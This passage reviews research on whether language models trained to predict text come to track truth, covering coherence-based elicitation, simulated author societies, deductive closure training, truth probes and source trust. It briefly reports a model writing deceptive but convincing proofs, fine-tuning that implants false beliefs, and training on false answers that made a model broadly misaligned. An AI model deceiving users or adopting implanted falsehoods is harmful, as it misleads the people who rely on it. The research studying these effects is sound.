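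They also discuss conspiracy theories, and reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and so start with much lower coherence. This is reasonable for falsehoods that contradict well-documented facts. If our 100-bit false rule had to make exceptions for 40 problems whose correct answers were common knowledge, listing which 40 would take about 238 more bits, and the true rule would be clearly shorter. But a falsehood about a subject few people have written about needs few exceptions, and believers in a popular falsehood have often already written explanations for the facts that contradict it. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training data are enough to single out the best set of answers.

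### What the experiments compare

The main experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model repeatedly re-answered some of 100 problems with its current answers to others in the prompt. After 40 rounds, its accuracy on 200 separate problems had risen from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, without any labels. Worked answers in a prompt could also help in other ways, such as by showing the model how to lay out a solution, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on the same problems with different prompting, so the method may have recovered an ability the model already had.

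In early runs, the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these answers were highly coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt.

Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, on request, incorrect but convincing ones. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. But when it scored groups of about five related solutions, the honest ones did more to make one another predictable, a difference that the separate scores did not show. The experiment did not make the deceptive solutions follow a common false rule, so it provides little evidence about coherent falsehoods.

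A comparison of priors supports the theorem only loosely. The researchers measured how coherent the answers of eight language models were under different priors, and compared this with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. These ratings are at best a rough substitute for truth. As the priors got larger, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for base models and least for models with ordinary assistant training.

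The paper's appendix has a result closer to the example of the movement. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, although the emotional ones were the minority. The model eventually answered a question about how photosynthesis works by writing of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the set-up lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style, not accuracy. Still, the answers became more coherent as the model settled into one persona, and there was no sign that this persona was better informed.

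### When coherence counts as evidence

Philosophers have similarly asked whether a more coherent set of witness reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee this. They assume that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. One of their examples compares two sets of three claims. The table gives the probability, before any reports, that a given number of the claims are false, and the probability that all three are true once three sources have asserted them.

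| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if sources are strong | All true, if sources are weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

A strong source is ten times as likely to assert a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and a weak source is twice as likely. Set B is more probable with strong sources and Set A with weak ones, so whichever set we call more coherent is less probable at some level of reliability. Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true, so a difference in initial plausibility doesn't explain the reversal. Bovens and Hartmann suggest that the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

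In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) points out that a measure could avoid their example by giving both sets the same coherence. He also proves a separate result for the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim and each is either fully reliable or guessing, but we don't know which. Any measure of coherence that always tracks the truth in such cases must give them all the same value, so it can't tell them apart. If the chance of reliability is 10%, agreement between the witnesses raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 33%, or from 30% to 45%. If the chance of reliability is 60%, the order reverses, and the two claims reach 97% and 94%. Guessers rarely agree on something improbable, so agreement on an improbable claim is a strong sign that the witnesses are reliable, provided that reliable witnesses are common enough. *On the alleged impossibility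 of coherence* (2007) argues that defenders of coherence have several ways around both results.

Qiu and colleagues measure coherence by the joint probability of the answers. This measure fails Olsson's test if the probabilities date from before the reports. If the probabilities already took account of every document and its author's reliability, the most coherent set of answers would by definition be the most probable. But the model would then have had to work out the authors' reliability first, and coherence could not substitute for doing so.

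Coherence can still be strong evidence, but Olsson names two conditions. Each report must make its own claim at least somewhat more probable, and the reports must be independent of one another. Several doubtful witnesses who separately tell the same story can then make it very likely to be true. If they agreed on the story beforehand, or if each report is worthless by itself, their agreement adds nothing.

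## The view that prediction keeps the contradictions until a further step removes them

A language model should give the word "alcohol" a high probability after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and a low one after "When driving, it is safe to drink". Training on a corpus that contains the first sentence teaches the first prediction directly, but the training loss doesn't explicitly require the second. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the loss doesn't check whether a model's predictions in one context are consistent with its predictions in another. The loss also rewards frequency matching where documents disagree, so on the third view a base model should reproduce the spread of opinion in its corpus until some further step makes it settle on an answer.

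Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that this is no defect in a base model. People ought to have consistent beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions, but a base model's task is to capture a body of text that is full of them. Even if the network builds an internal picture of the world, that picture does its job as long as it helps predict the text, and a simpler, inaccurate picture might help more. Hofweber and colleagues think the standard changes when developers go on to reward truthful answers, for instance by having people rate what the model writes. (They concede that raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true.)

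This argument is about what we can reasonably require of a base model. Training might still produce a consistent model as a by-product, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### A society of authors with consistent rankings

Betz and Richardson started from contradictions in real models such as XLM-RoBERTa (2019), which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suspected that circles like this come from the discursive dilemma, in which majority views contradict each other although every voter is consistent. To test this, they needed to know exactly what each author in the corpus believed, so they simulated the authors.

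The paper uses an artificial language with 200 names and two relations. In the tennis example, every sentence says that one player is taller or shorter than another. If A is taller than B, then B is shorter than A and not taller. If B is also taller than C, then A is taller than C. The last rule makes the dilemma possible, because it allows three claims that cannot all be true even though any two of them can be true together.

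Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranks some of the players by height and writes only comparisons that agree with that ranking. The texts contain short arguments. For example, player 2 is taller than player 1 and player 9 is shorter than player 1, so player 2 is taller than player 9. Betz and Richardson varied how much of the ranking the authors shared and whether an author could compare players who were far apart in it. Each society wrote 101,000 texts. For each society, they trained a separate network, starting from random parameters, to fill in gaps and continue texts, using 100,000 of that society's texts and no other data.

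The researchers measured a network's degree of belief by hiding the relation between two names and taking the probability that the network assigned to "taller". They compared this with the vote ratio, counting an author who expressed no opinion as half a vote for each side. Where more than two thirds of the authors expressed an opinion, the average squared difference was between 0.010 and 0.024, depending on the type of society. This corresponds to a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points, so the networks' probabilities for individual claims were fairly close to the vote ratios.

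The networks' degrees of belief followed the vote ratios much less closely where few authors had an opinion. When no author expressed one, the vote ratio was 50% by definition, but the typical degree of belief was 34 to 44 points away from that. The networks were fairly sure about comparisons that appeared in none of their documents. Some of these answers may have followed from what the authors did write, and others may have been unfounded guesses.

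The networks also inherited contradictions. Some violated up to a fifth of the constraints the researchers tested, and networks tended to violate more constraints when their society's vote ratios also violated more (a correlation of 0.54). Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that voting caused the contradictions, since they see no other explanation. But that correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between networks, so other causes could also have contributed substantially.

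Betz and Richardson also count some coherent forecasts as violations. Suppose three authors rank players A, B and C from tallest to shortest in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them say that A is taller than B, two thirds that B is taller than C, and two thirds that C is taller than A. Betz and Richardson borrow a rule from fuzzy logic, under which three such claims are in violation if the two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than one. Here they add up to 1.33. But the three figures are coherent as forecasts of what a randomly chosen author will write. Each author accepts two of the three claims, so the probabilities add up to two, the most that probability theory allows. The paper's example of a violation, with degrees of belief of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, also stays within that limit.

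Some of the measured inconsistency is therefore disagreement between authors, which the network reproduces correctly. It becomes a contradiction when someone takes the likelier answer to each question as the model's verdict. But disagreement probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson found that the beliefs of similar networks came closer to obeying the laws of probability after further training.

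Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it is still an open question how far this carries over to natural language. They cite Shwartz and Choi, who found that language models match reporting frequencies well for common judgements but are systematically biased for rare ones. This finding fits the pattern in the artificial societies.

### Training a model on the implications of its beliefs

The second half of the 2022 experiment added a further step of 600 rounds. In each round, the researchers prompted the network with 200 sentences it rated as likely, and it continued each into five texts. A program threw out malformed sentences and kept only texts that had at least six well-formed sentences and were among the 15% the network rated highest. The program then hid the relations in these sentences, and the network trained on filling them in. No part of the program checked the logic, and the network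 received no information about which sentences were true.

The step can work because the original texts contained arguments and the network had learned to write them. Suppose it gives a probability of 70% to each of three claims that can't all be true: A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. Prompted with the first claim, it may write the second and then conclude that A is taller than C, a sentence it had given a probability of only 30%. Training on that sentence lowers the probability it gives to the third claim. Betz and Richardson found that the networks sometimes wrote sentences they had given a low probability, and that far more of the sentences followed from earlier ones than contradicted them.

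For societies of 15 authors who disagreed strongly and could compare only nearby players, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%, and the remaining violations were smaller. Running the same loop with texts from the original corpus produced no comparable improvement, so extra training alone does not explain the result. The largest gains came in societies where authors disagreed a lot, whose networks had started out least consistent.

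Self-training also changed the networks' confidence, which Betz and Richardson measured as the average of (1 − 2x)², where x is a degree of belief, so that a belief of 50% counts as zero and certainty counts as one. Before self-training, most networks were more confident than the vote ratios justified, except in large societies with strong disagreement. In the overconfident networks, confidence dropped sharply, usually to below the level of the votes, and then slowly rose again. Some ended up above that level. Betz and Richardson suggest that this may be reasonable, since by then the network has made its beliefs consistent with one another.

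The beliefs changed most in the early rounds and then settled, and their distance from the starting point levelled off. Networks that started out more consistent changed less.

The experiment did not measure truth, although Betz and Richardson call the final state "epistemically superior". The players have no actual heights, only places in the authors' rankings. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that "there is no ground truth", so the experiment cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified. They propose adding a true ranking so that later experiments can test this.

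Two of the three claims in XLM-RoBERTa's circle about Berlin, Warsaw and Paris are false, since Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw and both are well north of Paris. Reversing any one claim removes the contradiction, but reaching the true order requires reversing both false ones. A process that stopped as soon as the claims were consistent could easily stop at a false order.

In the 2023 paper, the networks were given new evidence after the self-training. With continued self-training, they updated related beliefs roughly as the rules of probability require, but without self-training their beliefs did not stay coherent. The same process would presumably spread the consequences of false evidence just as well.

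### Checking the result against facts

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar step to English text, where one can check the answers. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

One of their tests shows how little a model may infer from a sentence it has learned. They trained Llama 2 on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence". It then correctly answered 95.3% of questions that asked for a person's parent, as the training sentences had stated it, but only 2.2% of questions that asked for the parent's child. Deductive Closure Training raised accuracy on the questions about the child to 48.3% but lowered it on the questions about the parent to 87.9%.

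The method starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program then considers every way of marking the statements true or false and picks the most probable one that is consistent. Finally, the model trains on the results.

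Suppose the seed is the statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom, and the model gives it a probability of 60%. The model gives 30% to an implication, that country music and the steam train come from the same country, and 80% to a contradicting statement, that country music originated in the United States. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradicting statement false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradicting statement true, which are their more likely values, and the score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore marks the seed as false, although the model alone gave it a 60% probability of being true.

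The main test used CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. A separate part of it contains 250 pairs of similar claims, and only one claim in each pair is true. In one pair, the claims are that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The table gives the results when the model wrote its own seeds and had no correct labels to train on.

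| Training | Accuracy on single claims | Pairs with both claims called true | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| Likely seeds only | 80.0% | 20.4% | 72.2% |
| With contradictions | not given | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 83.5% | 19.2% | 73.0% |
| The same, without the consistency check | 77.5% | not given | not given |

Unlike the results from the artificial societies, this result is evidence that such a step can make a model more accurate. But most of the gain came from training on seeds that the model already rated as likely, without any implications or contradictions. On single claims, this simpler version was not significantly worse than the best one. When the model trained on everything it had generated, removing the consistency check lowered accuracy by six points.

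Adding contradictions to the seeds improved consistency on pairs but not accuracy. The share of pairs with both claims called true fell from 20.4% to 12.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. A model can avoid calling both claims true by rejecting the false one or by rejecting both.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The model's answers to related questions must be right with probability at least p, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least 1/p on average. If the model now has a 50% chance of answering correctly and its related answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct related answer must raise that chance to at least 62.5%. If the related answers are right only 40% of the time, the chance would have to rise to 125%, which is impossible.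 The guarantee therefore doesn't apply in subjects where the model is mostly wrong, which are also where a coherent falsehood is most likely to survive. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method may preserve errors in some domains, and that someone could use it to train a model on logically consistent false claims.

These two experiments are several years old and used small models, but later work has kept the general idea. REPAIR, a 2025 method described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), turns a model's noisy comparisons into a ranking and adds logically consistent comparisons to the model's training data. Betz and Richardson's networks did something similar with tennis players, but in REPAIR a separate procedure computes the ranking. Internal Coherence Maximization, also from 2025, looks for labels that a model can predict from one another, and Qiu and colleagues'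 work on coherence generalises such methods.

### A book whose pages disagree

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, has compared a language model to a book that names pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Batson says it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. A book has no opinion beyond what is on each page, and on this comparison a model that contradicts itself is drawing on different parts of itself.

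The comparison comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to the claim that a banana is yellow, and then to the claim that it is red. The model answered both correctly. The researchers had expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

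Instead, the researchers found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One group responds when the colour and the fruit match and pushes the answer towards "yes", while the other responds when they do not match and pushes it towards "no". When the researchers weakened the internal signal for yellow and strengthened the one for red, the answer to the yellow question changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum.

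The Decoder reports that Claude's mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming the statement are not connected. That goes further than Kamath and colleagues, who conclude only that checking an answer and computing one involve distinct mechanisms. The two could still overlap considerably, since the checking heads rely on the model's internal signals for bananas and colours. With separate mechanisms, a model could state a fact and then deny the sentence that expresses it, but the model in this experiment did not.

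Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained as an assistant, and that training had evidently not merged the two mechanisms. Still, the comparison with a book is incomplete, because the pages of a book never alter one another, while the self-training experiments showed that what a network writes in one place can become training data that changes its answers elsewhere.

### How consistent large models are

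To measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent, researchers first need to estimate its degree of belief in each claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a claim is true, then dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", with equivalent answers counted under each. If the model gives 60% to "yes", 20% to "no" and the rest to evasive answers, its degree of belief is 75%. In a base model, however, this figure may mostly reflect how often people answer "yes" to such questions.

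Richardson and colleagues work with the probabilities of single words, which they first adjust for how many other words would fit, because a good continuation can have a low probability when there are many alternatives. The small model SmolLM2 gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55% after "A computer is not an", but this became 58% after the adjustment, compared with 0.1% after "A computer is an". They also correct for how easily a model could meet a constraint by chance, so that a score of zero means no better than chance and one means perfect. On their tests of negation, mutually exclusive claims and consistency, current pre-trained models did poorly, and larger models met some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

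However, users of large models can see that they answer many questions consistently, even though their training documents disagree. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 350 families of reworded questions. The model was least consistent on nested negations ("it is not the case that X is not Y"), at 50%, followed by conditional fallacies at 84% and propositional logic at 86%. Asking it to reason step by step helped with nested negations but made little difference overall.

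The third view can explain much of this consistency. Suppose every author has a complete and consistent ranking. Each author can then accept at most two of three claims that form a circle (A above B, B above C, C above A). The shares of authors who accept each claim therefore add up to at most two, so at least one share is two thirds or lower. If more than two thirds of authors support each claim in a set of three, the majority cannot contradict itself. A model that copies the votes and gives the most popular answer will therefore be consistent on most well-documented facts. The threshold is higher for longer chains, rising from two thirds with three linked claims to nine tenths with ten.

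For the same reason, consistency is limited evidence of truth. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's consistency across contexts as a measure of its credibility, but a model that reproduced the proportions of views in its training documents would also answer consistently about a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

GPT-5.4 is also a poor test of what prediction alone produces, because OpenAI trained it further after pre-training. Besides, the answers to questions about nested negation follow from the wording, so a model could fail on them even if its training documents had never disagreed. A better test would compare a base model with the assistant made from it, using linked questions on which the training documents are closely divided.

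*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for contradictions in models' moral judgements. It asks three questions about each scenario, translates the answers into formal logic and compares them in pairs. This method can detect two answers that contradict each other, but it would miss a contradiction that appears only when all three are combined, as in the circle of cities.

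## Whether predicting text rewards a model for tracking which documents are true

A base model can predict a document better if it works out how reliable the document is. Suppose 10% of documents are unreliable and half of their claims are false, while only 5% of claims in the other documents are false. The first claim in a document is then 9.5% likely to be false. If it is false, the document is 53% likely to be unreliable, and the chance that the next claim is also false rises to 29%. After two false claims, that chance is 46%. A model that treated every claim separately would stay at 9.5% and predict the rest of the document worse.

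On the view that reconciliation recovers the truth, a model that learns to track reliability could recover it by weighting sources by their record, much as the Dawid–Skene method does. On the view that prediction keeps the contradictions, tracking reliability only helps a model continue each document as its author would, following false claims with more false claims. On the compression view, the model may be sorting documents into consistent accounts, regardless of which is true.

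### How often false claims occur together

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

They tested this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%. So if one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from 2.1% to 4.3%.

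These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Labels of this kind record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also contains an event labelled certain-false. Events reported as not having happened cluster in these articles, but false statements may not. The flight websites discussed earlier are more direct evidence, because they differed so much in accuracy that a site with one wrong departure time was more likely than average to have another.

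### The gain in bits

To study the effect on its own, Ravfogel and colleagues made an artificial corpus in which every document has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. A document might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the documents, the true ones, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes. True and random documents don't differ in style or wording, so the only clue to whether the second attribute will be correct is whether the first one was.

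A model that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores this clue will give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ in every document. Compared with a model that uses the clue, it loses an extra log₂(1/ρ) bits on each true document and an extra log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on each false one. When the list of attributes is long, the average gain from using the clue is therefore

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)),

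which is the binary entropy of ρ. The gain is greatest when half the documents are true, at one bit per document. When 99% are true, it is 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from the few false documents, on each of which the model that ignores the clue loses 6.6 extra bits.

In this corpus, a wrong first attribute guarantees that the document is false. Real text gives much weaker clues. On the news figures, knowing whether one event is certain-false saves only about 0.0003 bits, on average, when predicting another's label. The savings add up over a long document, and the clues are probably stronger on a conspiracy website than in a news article. But the size of the reward in a real corpus is unknown, and it could be small compared with the reward for learning other things.

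### How a small network computes the signal

Ravfogel and colleagues then examined how a single-layer network solves the task. When it reads a subject, it adds a signal for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts a signal for the subject itself. When it reads an attribute, it adds a signal for the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts one for the attribute.

If the document gives Paris as the capital of France, the subject contributes "+Paris −France" and the attribute contributes "+France −Paris", so the two cancel. If it gives Rome instead, the total is "+Paris −France +Italy −Rome", and nothing cancels. If these four signals are equally strong and at right angles to one another, their total is twice as long as any one of them.

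The network next reads "Churchill's nationality" and adds a signal for "British". It then rescales the sum to a fixed length, a standard step called layer normalisation. In the true case the sum contains little else, so "British" stays large after the rescaling and the network predicts it with confidence. In the false case the leftover terms take up much of the fixed length, so "British" shrinks. The signal for "Paris" also remains in the sum, and the theoretical analysis shows that it is as strong as the one for "British". Both effects lower the network's confidence, which improves its predictions because the second attribute in a false document is random.

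Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear classifier could separate true from false sequences using this network's output after the first attribute. A network that they let learn its own vectors for subjects and attributes learned a similar solution, in which the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute point in roughly opposite directions.

The network learned the task in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true documents, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false first attribute. The signal that separates true from false appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches, after roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the network became less confident in its predictions on false documents. With 99.9% true documents, the signal appeared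 later. With no false documents, the network never developed it, even when fully trained.

The researchers saw the same order of events when they trained small networks on English sentences about real people and places, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. So the effect does not depend on four-token documents, but the researchers still chose the pairs to fit the hypothesis.

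They tested Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, by asking it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after other sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. They could raise its probability, even after false sentences, by shifting the model's activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones.

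The hypothesis predicts this result, which shows that Llama's predictions depend on whether the preceding sentences were true, but does not show why. Language models readily continue patterns in a prompt, such as a list of wrong answers. A model might have learned to do this from many kinds of text, even if false claims never clustered in its training data.

### What counts as true in these experiments

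In the four-token corpus, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. The network detects a false document by comparing the text with what it has memorised, and it would do the same if the most frequent attribute were wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that language models encode as consistency with most of the training data.

The errors in the corpus are also random, so the false documents do not agree with one another. Suppose instead that they all follow one wrong rule, which gives each subject a single wrong attribute. A model that has memorised both rules and knows which one a document follows can predict the second attribute perfectly, while a model that ignores the clue loses H₂(ρ) bits. The gain from tracking the kind of document is therefore the same as before. In both cases, a model lowers its training loss by telling two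 groups of documents apart, and knowing which group is right does not lower it further.

Predicting text does not reward a model for stating the truth more often, even if the model tracks reliability perfectly. When a document is false, the model predicts it better by giving the correct attribute a lower probability. To produce a reconciled judgement, the model must apply its information about reliability to questions that don't indicate an author.

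### Groups of authors who resemble one another

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier account of how this might happen. It suggested that truthful authors resemble one another, for example in writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model can then learn to recognise such authors as a group, a "truthful persona", by these shared features, and predict that a member of the group will be right about a subject even if it has not seen that author write about it.

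Joshi and colleagues ran their main tests on Alpaca, a small model trained as an assistant, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question, before it had written anything. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. They think the probe probably picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it, since there was no answer yet to read.

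They then trained Alpaca further on correct answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts.

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA, automatic rating | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human rating | Truthful on other misconceptions, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |

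Correct answers about one subject cannot teach a model the facts about another, so the training must have changed something more general. But the model may not have learned to recognise truth. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. A model that learned to be sceptical of any such question would improve a great deal on this test. On the separate set of misconceptions, the gain from truthful training was only five points, well within the margin of error.

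Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on arithmetic, where they could control what the authors in the corpus believed. Each invented operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to be the true one. Some simulated authors mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. The networks then had to predict which meaning new authors would use for an operator they had not been seen using. If the original authors formed a truthful and an untruthful group, the networks predicted that a new author who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth. If each original author was truthful about a different mix of operators, the networks predicted that such a new author would use the false meaning for the fourth, because the most similar original author had used it.

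Probes could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation from the network's activations, whichever kind of author was writing. They recovered the true answer more than 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, while control probes for an unrelated answer stayed below 50%. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author, which means it kept the contradictions in its corpus and could still sort them. Because the researchers chose the true meanings at random, nothing about the meanings themselves made one group of authors truthful.

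In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became in general. It stated the wrong answers, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. When the researchers presented a false fact as part of a coherent story, the model came to believe it more deeply and became less misaligned. One reading, which fits the persona idea, is that a model can adapt to false text either by changing its view of the facts or by taking on the character of someone who says false things, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the model's internal inconsistency.

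### Learning more from a source with a good record

The discussion so far concerns how a model predicts an author it can recognise. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a source's record also changes how much a model learns from it.

They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions. Each definition had a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A matching question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The two tags were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each.

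In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions, so nothing in this stage showed which definitions were correct. The model still answered later questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost the same for both tags, so a closer fit to the reliably tagged definitions does not explain the difference. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

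They also made the tags less dependable. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was right, the model relied only on whether the definition fitted the questions. But when the tags were correct 95% of the time, the source's general record outweighed the direct evidence about a particular alias, and the model accepted wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

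The cause is uncertain. The researchers found that a training step on a definition with the reliable tag pushed the model's parameters in a direction more similar to the one that would improve its answers about that alias, but they could not establish why. It is also unexplained why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. Perhaps training had lowered the weight it gave the unreliable tag more than it had raised the weight it gave the reliable one.

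An experiment with more natural documents found much less sensitivity to sources. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents that supported a false claim, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They prepared versions that cited well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all. The model believed the claim equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

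The two results are compatible. Pythia was trained on thousands of questions that showed which tag to trust, and both tags appeared in the same training data. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, all the documents about a claim supported it, so training never required the model to distinguish credible sources from doubtful ones. But the model accepted a false claim more fully if it had assigned the claim a higher probability before training.

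### Formal style and the majority

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) made a model choose between conflicting documents. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies, with different dates and places of birth, universities, fields of study and employers. They presented one biography in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in a second style. After training Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they counted how often it gave a higher probability to the version in the first style. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

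| First style | Second style | First style's version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The people were fictional and each version had equal support, so a model that relied only on frequency would have favoured neither. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong (64.8%) when the researchers replaced the short, plain test sentences with ones in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching their style. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

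Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal text because it has agreed more often with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model then preferred that group's version even for people who had no neutral texts. When the neutral texts supported both groups equally, it had no preference.

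The preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when neutral texts supported both equally often, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. This is good evidence that the preference depends on agreement with other documents and not on formality itself. But the evidence comes from further training on artificial biographies, and nobody has run the same test on a full pre-training corpus.

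### Sources in a prompt

Most of the 2026 work on source trust gives trained models conflicting information in a prompt. This shows which sources the models have come to favour, but not how they weighed documents during training.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. In nearly 670,000 trials, the size of a model's revision correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The models did have some information about reliability, since their own ratings of the sites correlated at 0.41 with the real scores. When the researchers asked for these ratings first, the revisions correlated moderately with them (0.46). Larger and newer models did not use reliability any better, though the newest one tested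 was GPT-5.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models chose between conflicting claims about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the sources did not exist, the models must have relied on the type of source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested real outlets and found that most models favoured left-leaning and centrist ones, and that asking the models to avoid bias did little to change this.

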